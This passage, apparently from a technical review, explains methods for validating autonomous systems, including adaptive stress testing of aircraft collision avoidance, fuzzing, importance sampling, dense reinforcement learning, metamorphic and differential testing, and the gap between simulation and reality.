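Their method treats the surroundings as an opponent. At every time step of a simulation, a program chooses the *disturbances*, which can be anything in the environment that varies by chance, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The tester supplies a model of how probable each disturbance x is when the simulation is in state s, written p(x | s). The program looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

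p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on condition that the simulation ends in a failure.

It finds this sequence by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward:

- At each step, the program receives log p(x | s), so an improbable disturbance costs it a lot and a normal one costs little.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus R.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses d, the distance by which the system escaped. For two aircraft, d is how close they came to each other.

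Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough that every failure scores higher than every run without one, the run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure. The distance d speeds up the search because it distinguishes near misses from runs in which little happened.

The whole loop looks like this:

```
best_score = minus infinity
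repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    reset the simulator to the starting situation
    score = 0, path = empty list
    while the system has not failed and time remains:
        choose a disturbance x
        score = score + log p(x | s)
        advance the simulator one step using x
        add x to path
    if the system failed:  score = score + R
    otherwise:             score = score - d
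    use the score to improve future choices of x
    if score > best_score: save path and score as the best so far
return the best path
```

Suppose the delivery drone takes ten seconds to lower a parcel. In each second the air is calm with probability 0.9, gusts strongly with probability 0.09 or gusts violently with probability 0.01. The parcel hits the washing line after one violent gust or three strong ones. A particular sequence of one violent gust and nine calm seconds has probability 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.0039. A particular sequence of three strong gusts and seven calm seconds has probability 0.09³ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.00035. The search would return a sequence with one violent gust, because it is about eleven times as likely.

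### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. Both systems monitor nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or level off, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when the system was not giving them instructions. The probabilities of these manoeuvres came from a statistical model of radar data covering all US airspace.

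The researchers had only a compiled version of the prototype, so they could not read or set its internal state. They instead searched over seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

It chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible choices. The algorithm spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well, but keeps trying neglected branches in case they turn out better. There are so many possible seeds that picking a new one every time would reveal little about any of them, so the researchers limited the number of branches. After 100 visits to one point in the tree, the search could have tried only about 25 seeds there.

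The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations for each. In a separate comparison on a laptop, plain random simulation given the same computing time as the search found none. The 18% is a poor guide to the risk of flying with ACAS X, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then steered them towards one. In the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

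Most of the failures had several causes. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, but by then was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it.

With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some exposed a weakness in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X uses messages between pairs of aircraft to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they go round it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so they all follow the same instruction and gain no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search had no information about it. Finding it is therefore good evidence that the method can uncover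 real design weaknesses, including ones that arise only when several machines interact.

Lee and colleagues also built a version that compares two systems. It runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards the search when one system fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 that led to a near collision only with ACAS X and 22 that did so only with TCAS. ACAS X was therefore safer overall but worse in some situations. ACAS X warns later to reduce unnecessary alarms, and this sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. A developer of driverless cars could use the same comparison to look for things that a software update has made worse.

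### Cars and near-identical failures

Adaptive stress testing has since spread to flight management systems, driving software and large language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the aviation work. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simple simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed.

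The researchers tested three arrangements of pedestrians, and the search found a collision in each. The car was at fault in only one. Its software ignored people until they stepped into the road, which left very little time to brake, so the researchers recommended that it also account for people beyond the kerb. In the other two, the pedestrian was at fault, and the designer could not learn from the collision what to improve.

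The researchers also compared tree search with a neural network that learns to choose disturbances. In all three arrangements, the network found collisions that were more likely to occur. In the hardest, with two pedestrians, it needed about a million simulation steps, compared with 1.6 billion for tree search. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because the tree-search figure is the average for one run, about 16 million steps, multiplied by 100 to allow for repeated runs.

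Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, show how repetitive the results can be. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked too close to a car that had already stopped. This happens because the objective favours likelier failures. The likeliest failure has many near-copies, in which the pedestrian walks slightly faster or a few centimetres to the left, and each can outscore a less likely failure of a different kind.

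Corso and colleagues then added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found:

| Kind of failure | Original reward | With a reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the new reward, the search found two kinds of failure that engineers could address. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded only collisions in which the car had broken a formal set of driving rules, which steers the search away from crashes no car could avoid. The first change requires the tester to define what makes two failures different, and the second requires a definition of what counts as the car's fault. The number of failures found means little by itself, since 25 failures may all have one cause.

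### Evolutionary search and fuzzing

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every disturbance. Evolutionary search and fuzzing can work without one, which makes them easier to set up but also more likely to return far-fetched scenarios.

*Evolutionary search* starts with a small population of scenarios and scores each one by how badly the system did. It then combines parts of the high-scoring scenarios, makes random changes and repeats the process with the new scenarios. *Fuzzing* comes from software testing, where it means running a program on many altered inputs. A fuzzer for driving software picks a stored scenario, changes it a little, runs it and stores the new version if it is dangerous or unusual enough.

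Fuzzers differ in how they pick the scenario to change. Xu and colleagues borrow a rule from an earlier fuzzer, MDPFuzz, which favours scenarios where a small change makes a large difference to the result:

sensitivity = (change in the system's score) / (size of the change to the scenario)

Suppose increasing the wind by 0.5 metres per second lowers the drone's score by 40 points near a washing line and by 5 points over an open lawn. The sensitivities are 80 and 10 points per metre per second, so the fuzzer will spend more time near the washing line. This rule makes sense because a steep drop in the score often means that a failure is close, but it can miss a failure that occurs without an earlier decline in the score.

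*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoCoMagic, a tool that uses evolutionary search to compare two versions of driving software. It evolves one population of driving scenarios and another of changes to them, such as adding a pedestrian or making it rain. Each change comes with a rule that the car should either slow down or keep its steering unchanged. The search score measures how much more one version breaks the rule than the other.

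The researchers compared an original and a retrained version of InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, in the Carla simulator. In one scenario, CoCoMagic put a pedestrian on a crossing and changed the weather from clear to rainy. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version passed close to the pedestrian without slowing enough.

With 500 simulations per run, CoCoMagic found cases with an average score of 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. It also found far more distinct cases under most settings, though the genetic algorithm overtook it when the researchers accepted milder differences and counted only cases that were very unlike one another. Because the genetic algorithm did no better than random search on average score, testers should always include random search as a baseline.

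Yousefizadeh and colleagues measured the effect of keeping scenarios realistic by starting the search from recorded driving and penalising scenarios that strayed far from it. Compared with a search that had neither restriction, this one produced scenarios 47% closer to the recordings, but it found 34% fewer distinct cases and the average score was 35% lower. A developer checking a routine update may accept this, because failures close to everyday driving will affect the most customers. The restrictions are a poor choice for finding unanticipated situations, because the recordings contain only what has already happened.

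### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

The most likely single path to failure may not show what usually goes wrong. In the drone example, one violent gust was eleven times as likely as any particular sequence of three strong gusts. But the violent gust can come in any of ten seconds, and there are 120 ways to place three strong gusts among those seconds. The total probability is therefore 3.9% for one violent gust in otherwise calm air and 4.2% for three strong gusts. Three strong gusts cause slightly more of these accidents, but a search for the most likely path would report the violent gust.

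The number of faults found is also a bad measure of how much safer a system has become, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Suppose a stress test finds 50 such faults, and ordinary driving reveals one fault that causes a failure every five years. Fixing the 50 faults prevents one failure per century of operation, while fixing the single fault prevents 20. Rare faults still matter to a large operator, since a fleet of 5,000 vehicles would have a failure from each of them about once a year.

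Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. This requires a distribution describing how common each scenario is. They conclude that neither scenario-based testing nor long-distance driving always improves safety more. Ordinary driving reveals faults roughly in proportion to how often they matter, while a directed search can find dangerous faults that would otherwise take years to appear.

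### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is plain Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws scenarios at random from a model of real conditions, runs them and counts the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the relative error of the estimate after n runs is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the probability of failure is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs.

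*Importance sampling* reduces this number. The tester draws scenarios from an altered distribution q, in which failures are more common than in the real distribution P, and corrects for the difference by giving each run x a weight:

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. A scenario that the altered simulation produces 10,000 times too often has a weight of 1/10,000, which corrects for the oversampling.

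Suppose the drone drops its parcel on someone only when three independent conditions coincide: a child is below, the wind gusts and satellite positioning fails. Each affects 1% of flights, so all three coincide on one flight in a million. The tester raises each to 21.5%:

| | Real conditions | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each condition | 1% | 21.5% |
| Frequency of all three together | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
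| Weight of a failed run | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Runs needed for 10% error | About 100 million | About 10,000 |

If 103 of 10,000 altered runs fail, the estimate is 103 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 1.03 in a million.

The saving depends on failed runs having similar weights. In this example, their weights are all the same. Suppose the drone also has a software fault that makes it drop the parcel on one flight in a million when none of the three conditions is present. The true failure rate is now two in a million. The altered simulation contains only half as many flights without any of the conditions, so each of these failures has a weight of about 2, 20,000 times that of the others. In 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing one is about 1 in 200. Almost every tester would therefore report about one in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. A tester who did see the fault would report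 about 200 in a million.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all these testers is exactly right. Importance sampling has this property whenever the altered distribution gives some probability to every scenario that could lead to a failure. But a tester usually makes only one estimate, so how much the estimates vary also matters. As a safeguard, testers can draw some runs from the original distribution, which keeps any weight from becoming very large. They can also check whether a few runs contribute most of the total.

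### Dense reinforcement learning

Choosing a good altered distribution by hand is feasible for three conditions but very hard for traffic, where dozens of vehicles make decisions many times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) trained a neural network to choose the distribution. They started with simulated traffic that imitated recordings of real driving. When a crash was possible, the network set the probability that one nearby vehicle would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All the other vehicles drove normally.

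The weight of a run is the product of the ratios P/q for all its time steps. If many vehicles behaved abnormally at every step, these products would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. Changing one vehicle's behavior at only a few moments keeps most of the ratios at 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the rest. In the main experiment, it removed 99.8% of the time steps. In a separate comparison, with networks trained only to cause crashes, the dense method succeeded but the ordinary method made no progress.

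Feng and colleagues then counted how many tests they needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within about 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
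| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that a computer added to its view of the road. Nobody could have driven 25 million ordinary tests there, so that number was calculated, and the speed-up compares it with a measured one. The simulated highway provides better evidence that the method is accurate, because the researchers also ran 234 million ordinary tests there. Crashes occurred in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic and 0.000016% with ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the experiment's precision, both overall and for separate types of crash.

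The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100, because the weights were uneven. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, roughly a tenth of the number required.

In one variant of the method, the researchers trained the network on runs that followed its own current choices. The network's final estimate of the crash rate was too low, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, an apparent sign of progress. It had probably concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others, as in the drone example. The version that worked collected its training data with a fixed policy.

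Several of the same researchers have since made the method part of a proposed safety assessment that independent assessors could carry out. An early version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), ran it in TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator, on a model of the urban test track. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) now divide the assessment into two tests. One resembles a driving test and checks basic skills, such as following another car, in selected situations of varying risk. The other places the car in simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate by importance sampling. Neither requires access to the car's software, so an assessor would not need to rely on the manufacturer's account of how it works.

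The skills test is a sensible addition, since Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The traffic test checks whether the car gets itself into danger, which a list of set situations can easily miss. A car that lingers in another driver's blind spot will meet more sudden lane changes than one that does not, even if both react equally well.

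### The limits of the model

A search can find only failures that its disturbances can produce. In the ACAS X experiments, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the system. Feng and colleagues varied the movement of vehicles on different road layouts but left out weather, temporary roadworks and several other parts of the driving environment.

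Formal verification checks a mathematical model exhaustively, so it can prove that a failure is impossible within the model. But Lee and colleagues point out that it has difficulty with large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of the system. Stress testing and importance sampling can handle a full simulator, but *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that they offer no guarantees because they do not necessarily try every scenario.

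The estimated rate also depends on the probabilities in the model. If each of the drone's three conditions affects 2% of flights instead of the 1% the model assumes, all three coincide on eight flights in a million. Ten thousand runs with the wrong model would still give an estimate of about one in a million. The statistical error would be small, and more runs would shrink it further, but it covers only the randomness of the runs and not errors in the model's probabilities.

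Both published examples contain errors of this kind that their authors acknowledge. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course regardless of where the car is, although real people often react to an approaching car. In the ACAS X simulation, some near collisions happened because a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Real pilots would be less likely to do this because they receive a traffic alert well beforehand, but the simulator did not model the effect of alerts. These failures are therefore less probable than the model implies. Zhao and colleagues add that engineers still lack a rigorous way to measure how closely a simulation matches reality and to convert any mismatch into an estimate of risk.

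A tester can at least check how much the estimate depends on uncertain probabilities by changing them and recalculating the weights for the same runs. For the drone, changing the probability of each condition from 1% to 2% raises the weight of a failed run from 0.0001 to 0.0008, and the estimate from 1.03 to 8.2 in a million. If plausible changes move the estimate that much, better data on gusts and positioning will be more useful than more runs. Recalculation cannot correct for a disturbance that was missing from every run.

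## Judging what a test result shows

Testers can define a near collision between aircraft by a distance in feet, so a program searching for near collisions can detect them. Many unanticipated situations have no such definition of failure. If the delivery drone meets a kite above a garden, it could wait, choose another spot or fly home, and the tester may have no rule for telling good choices from bad ones. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. Yousefizadeh and colleagues consider the lack of dependable oracles the main obstacle to testing autonomous systems.

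### Fixed rules and careful drivers

The simplest oracle is a fixed rule, such as "no collisions" or "never cross a red light". Such rules work even in situations nobody foresaw. Hitting a kite string, for example, is a collision even if no tester had thought of kites. But these rules cover only part of good driving. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues report that most test methods check no traffic rules or only simple ones. Rules about priority at junctions are harder to check because simulators such as Carla often do not provide the necessary map information.

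Testers also use warning measures such as *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If both travel at the same speed, the measure gives no warning, although the car may hit the lorry if the lorry brakes hard. A low value can also be harmless, so it is weaker evidence of a fault than a collision or traffic violation.

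Another oracle compares the system with a careful human driver. Suppose this driver reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second, the driver needs about 34 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and the car hits them, the car fails the test. If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the careful driver would have hit them too, at about 10 metres per second, so the tester might require only that the car do no worse.

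This verdict depends on how careful the imaginary driver is. Someone who had noticed children playing beside the road might have slowed to 8 metres per second, and could then have stopped in about 13 metres. If we model a driver who only reacts, we would excuse a collision that foresight would have prevented. There may be no data on what careful people do in very strange situations. Statistics on human driving can't fill this gap, because they are averages over many miles and can't be used to judge a single run. A managing director in Japan told Song and colleagues that such statistics are a reference for cars already in use, while certification scenarios set a minimum.

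### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic testing* can find faults without the tester knowing the right answer. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Yousefizadeh and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates sin(x). The tester may not know the correct value for any x, but adding 2π to x must not change the result, so a program that gives different answers for x and x + 2π has a fault.

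Changing the kite from red to blue should not change the drone's flight path, and adding a child below should not make the drone release the parcel sooner. The tester can check both without deciding how a drone should behave near kites.

Li and colleagues found a violation of such a rule in LMDrive, an autopilot that uses a language model. In one test, LMDrive merged safely into a road ahead of a vehicle that was approaching 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 metres away, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle should have made no difference, since the first was closer. Li and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which autopilots passed a case and then failed after testers merely rotated the arrangement of vehicles on the map.

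A violation shows that two runs are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. LMDrive's wait was unnecessary but safe. A consistent system can still be wrong. A program that returns zero for every x passes the sine test, and a drone that never releases a parcel passes both drone tests. The rule can be wrong too. "The car should slow down when it rains" is sensible on an open road, but a car already crawling in a queue may have no reason to slow further.

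### Differential testing

The comparison of the collision avoidance systems ACAS X and TCAS used *differential testing*, in which the tester gives two or more systems the same input and investigates any difference in their behaviour. This method requires no description of the situation, so a tester can use it on thousands of generated scenarios.

Differences in behavior are often harmless, however. Two robots can take different routes through a crowd and both be right. This is why CoCoMagic, the tool Yousefizadeh and colleagues built to compare software versions, also checks metamorphic rules. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, especially between systems trained on similar data. If both versions have learned to treat flooded roads as safe, both will drive into the water, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

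### AIProbe and impossible tasks

When an agent fails a test, it may have made a mistake, or the task may have been impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that tries to distinguish these cases by comparing the agent with an independent planner.

1. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks. It divides the range of each factor into equal intervals and draws a value from every interval, a method known as Latin hypercube sampling.
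2. A planner searches for any sequence of actions that completes the task safely. It can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model or training. It tries actions in the simulator, observes the results and backs up when it reaches a bad state.
3. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved. If it fails one, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the search establishes that no safe plan exists, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

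The researchers generated 10,000 tasks in each of several simple simulations and allowed the planner up to 90 minutes per task. They tested ordinary agents and agents with deliberate defects. The last column below covers agents that lacked important information and were also trained with an incomplete reward. All figures are averages over ten repetitions.

| Simulation | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Undecided | Solvable tasks failed by the ordinary agent | Solvable tasks failed by the defective agent |
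|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 9,975 | 25 | 0 | 263 | 96 |
| Three agents occupying three places | 9,939 | 48 | 13 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird, a game of flying between pipes | 1,375 | 933 | 7,692 | 268 | 675 |
| Crossing a room with lava on the floor | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 | 2,138 |

In the lava room, the ordinary agent failed 68% of all tasks but solved every task that had a solution, so more training could not have helped. Many of the rooms were impossible because the generator could cover anything from none to all of the floor with lava.

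In the aircraft test, the defective agents surprisingly failed less often than the ordinary ones. Mehta and colleagues found that they flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to keep them out of collisions. A tester who looked only at the number of failures would have preferred the agents with the faulty model.

AIProbe is less convincing in larger worlds. In Flappy Bird it left more than three-quarters of the tasks undecided. It could not attribute any failures for a simulated walking robot, because its planner depends on the same actions always producing the same response. They did not in that simulation, which is still far more predictable than road traffic.

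The planner can also try again, which no driver can do. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van. A planner that hits the child in one attempt can slow down before the van in the next, so it will classify the task as solvable. The agent gets only one attempt and could not see the child behind the van. Blaming the agent is fair only if something visible at the time, such as a ball rolling into the road, gave it a reason to slow down.

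### Judging the fallback

When a task is impossible, the tester can still judge what the system does instead. For example, no agent can cross a room blocked by lava, but one with an accurate model stays where it is, while one with a faulty model may put itself in danger by walking into the lava.

A fallback test might require the drone to climb clear of obstacles within 20 seconds of finding that it cannot deliver, with the parcel still attached and enough charge to get home. The same test works whether a kite, a thief or an unidentified object prevents the delivery, so the fallback is particularly useful to judge in situations that nobody anticipated.

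But a drone that abandons every delivery would pass all such tests. Li and colleagues point out that researchers rarely test for excessive caution. Testers need to include tasks the system can complete and count unnecessary fallbacks. The San Francisco blackout showed that they also need to test the fallback with many vehicles at once.

### False rejection and false acceptance

Even a clear rule can produce a misleading verdict if the test is badly designed. Li and colleagues use *false rejection* for tests that fail a system because the situation was impossible to handle, and *false acceptance* for tests it can pass without doing anything right.

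False rejection is common in simulated crash searches, where the other vehicles often cause the accident. These are the figures Li and colleagues collected from earlier work:

| Test method | Accidents found | Accidents not caused by the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, with other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
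| Carla Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

One proposal for making blame clear is to test only under *nominal conditions*, in which the vehicle has no mechanical faults, everyone else obeys the traffic rules and there are no temporary roadworks. But this excludes many of the situations that have caused trouble in practice, such as coned-off lanes. It is better to keep the scenarios that break these conditions and use a planner or a model of a careful driver to check whether a good system could have avoided the harm. This has to be checked separately from what caused the accident, because a car can often avoid a collision when someone else makes a mistake.

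False acceptance can happen by chance. In Li and colleagues' example, two vehicles approach a merge point at the same constant speed. They collide only if both are within 5 metres of the point at the same time, so their starting distances from it must differ by no more than 10 metres. If the tester picks each distance at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores the other vehicle will pass 81% of the tests.

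One proposal is to count a pass only if the car would have failed by keeping its speed. This rules out cases in which the car passes by luck, but a test set also needs situations in which keeping its speed is correct. If the tests included only real obstacles, a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag would still do well.

### From hard cases to easier ones

When a car passes tests that avoid both errors, testers usually want to draw conclusions about cases they didn't test. They often assume, as in human driving tests, that a system that passes the hardest cases will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if this assumption holds for it.

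One test case can be defined as at least as hard as another if every safe way of driving through it would also be safe in the other. For example, a car 24 metres before a merge point is moving at 4 metres per second. If its maximum acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, it needs at least 4 seconds to reach the merge point and arrives at 8 metres per second. To merge safely, it needs any vehicle approaching on the main road at 15 metres per second to be at least 60 metres from the merge point. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a stationary vehicle beyond the merge point must be at least 8 metres past it.

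Distances of 60 and 8 metres are therefore the hardest case in which the car can go first. At shorter distances it should wait. At 80 and 20 metres it has more room and time, so a rational autopilot that passed the hardest case would pass this test too.

The researchers tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four were modular, with separate software for tasks such as planning and control, and four were end-to-end AI systems. The tests covered merges, lane changes and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Five of the eight failed easier cases after passing harder ones:

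| Autopilot | Design | Safety failures in easier cases | Consistent braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% in lane changes | No |
| Autoware | Modular | None found | No |
| Carla | Modular | None found | No |
| LGSVL | Modular | None found | Yes |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% in merges, 3.8% in lane changes | No |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% at traffic lights | No |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% in merges | No |
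| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% in merges | No |

Apollo also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of merge tests. But the most frequent failures came at the boundary between waiting and going, when an autopilot went but could not get through first. At junctions with yield signs, this happened in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests for seven of the eight autopilots. The researchers concentrated the tests around this boundary, so these percentages are not accident rates. Three autopilots (Autoware, MILE and Transfuser) never completed a lane change, however much room they had.

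The results don't show how often commercial robotaxis behave this way, and each test involved only one conflict between vehicles. But one counterexample is enough to disprove the general assumption that passing a harder case means passing easier ones, and the researchers found several in very simple traffic. Three autopilots had no recorded violations, but passing a harder case doesn't guarantee that they would pass every easier one, because the researchers could try only some of the easier cases.

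### From a manoeuvre to its intermediate states

Testers also tend to assume that if a car completes a manoeuvre successfully, it would also succeed starting from any state it passed through on the way. If a car brakes safely from 30 metres per second, it seems reasonable to conclude that it can also brake safely when it starts at 27.5 metres per second from the point where it had slowed to that speed. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*.

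Braking is consistent if the distances for successive parts of a manoeuvre add up to the distance for the whole. A car that always brakes at the same rate b meets this condition, because slowing from speed v to speed w takes a distance of (v² − w²)/2b. In the experiment, only LGSVL braked consistently, and none of the eight systems accelerated consistently. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30 metres per second. Autoware needed 22.1 metres more in the same comparison.

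In one test, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 metres from a conflict point at 5 metres per second, accelerated and crossed safely ahead of another vehicle. Partway through, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second with the other vehicle 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from that state, the autopilot accelerated less and the vehicles collided.

The extra 22 to 26 metres in the braking results may come from the time the car needs to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes. A car that was already braking in the recorded drive has to do both again when a new test starts from that point, and at 27.5 metres per second it covers the extra distance in less than a second. If this is the cause, speed and position do not fully describe the car's state, and the tester should also record what the car has already detected and whether it is braking. Whatever the cause, a test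 that starts in the middle of a recorded drive may not reproduce what the car would have done there.

### Repeated runs and statistical criteria

Repeating a test helps account for chance variation. If a car passes the same case 20 times out of 20, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it fails that case at most 14% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row.

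Repetition also matters after a failure. A system tester in China told Song and colleagues that some critical failures occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, ten repeat runs will all succeed about 90% of the time, so ten passes are no reason to dismiss the original failure as a glitch.

Running the hardest merge 300 times does not show how the autopilot will perform on an easier merge that it handles differently. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the failure rate in scenarios drawn at random from actual use. This measure does not depend on the assumption that the autopilot behaves rationally, because it includes irrational failures in proportion to how often they would occur. However, it does not guarantee that the autopilot will handle any particular case correctly.

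Demonstrating a very low failure rate also requires a great deal of testing. Li and colleagues put the reliability required of driverless cars at about one failure in 100 million hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. Sifakis writes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee such a rate.

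A more modest approach is to test the assumption itself by drawing several easier cases at random after a car passes a hard one, and checking whether it passes those too. If the car fails 4% of easier cases, a sample of 20 has a 44% chance of containing no failures, so a small sample can be falsely reassuring. Li and colleagues would prefer developers to design autopilots to be rational and determinate, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI system.

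### Comparing simulation with reality

Nearly all these verdicts come from simulators, which can be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *false confidence*, when the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, from a *false alarm*, when it fails only in simulation.

Developers often compare a simulator with reality by recording the same drive in both and measuring how closely the speeds or positions match. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), for example, uses measures of correlation, error and frequency to compare real driving with tests that mix real and virtual vehicles. The results were broadly consistent, but traffic in the mixed tests showed stronger oscillations. Good correlation can hide an important error. If a simulated car always stops in 2 metres less than the real one, the two sets of stopping distances correlate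 perfectly, yet some real collisions will appear as near misses in the simulator.

It is therefore more informative to compare the verdicts. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios both ways:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 3 | 3 |

The simulator agrees with reality in 93 cases but misses four of the seven real failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for paired tests that report the count for each of the four combinations of passing or failing in simulation and in reality. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality, only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass or fail rates or how often a person had to take over.

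### A measured mismatch

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulated and real tests using a small robot car on an indoor track. They tested a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar and an end-to-end system that steered from camera images. Each system drove in four settings: a full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data (mixed reality), and a fully real test.

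On an easy course, both systems passed every run in every setting. The results differed on a harder course with an obstacle on a bend, and in a room that the end-to-end system had not seen in training:

| Failed runs | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
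| End-to-end system, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator made one system look better than it was and the other look worse, so a tester could not correct the results for both systems by making the pass criterion stricter or looser. For the end-to-end system, even the direction of the error changed between rooms.

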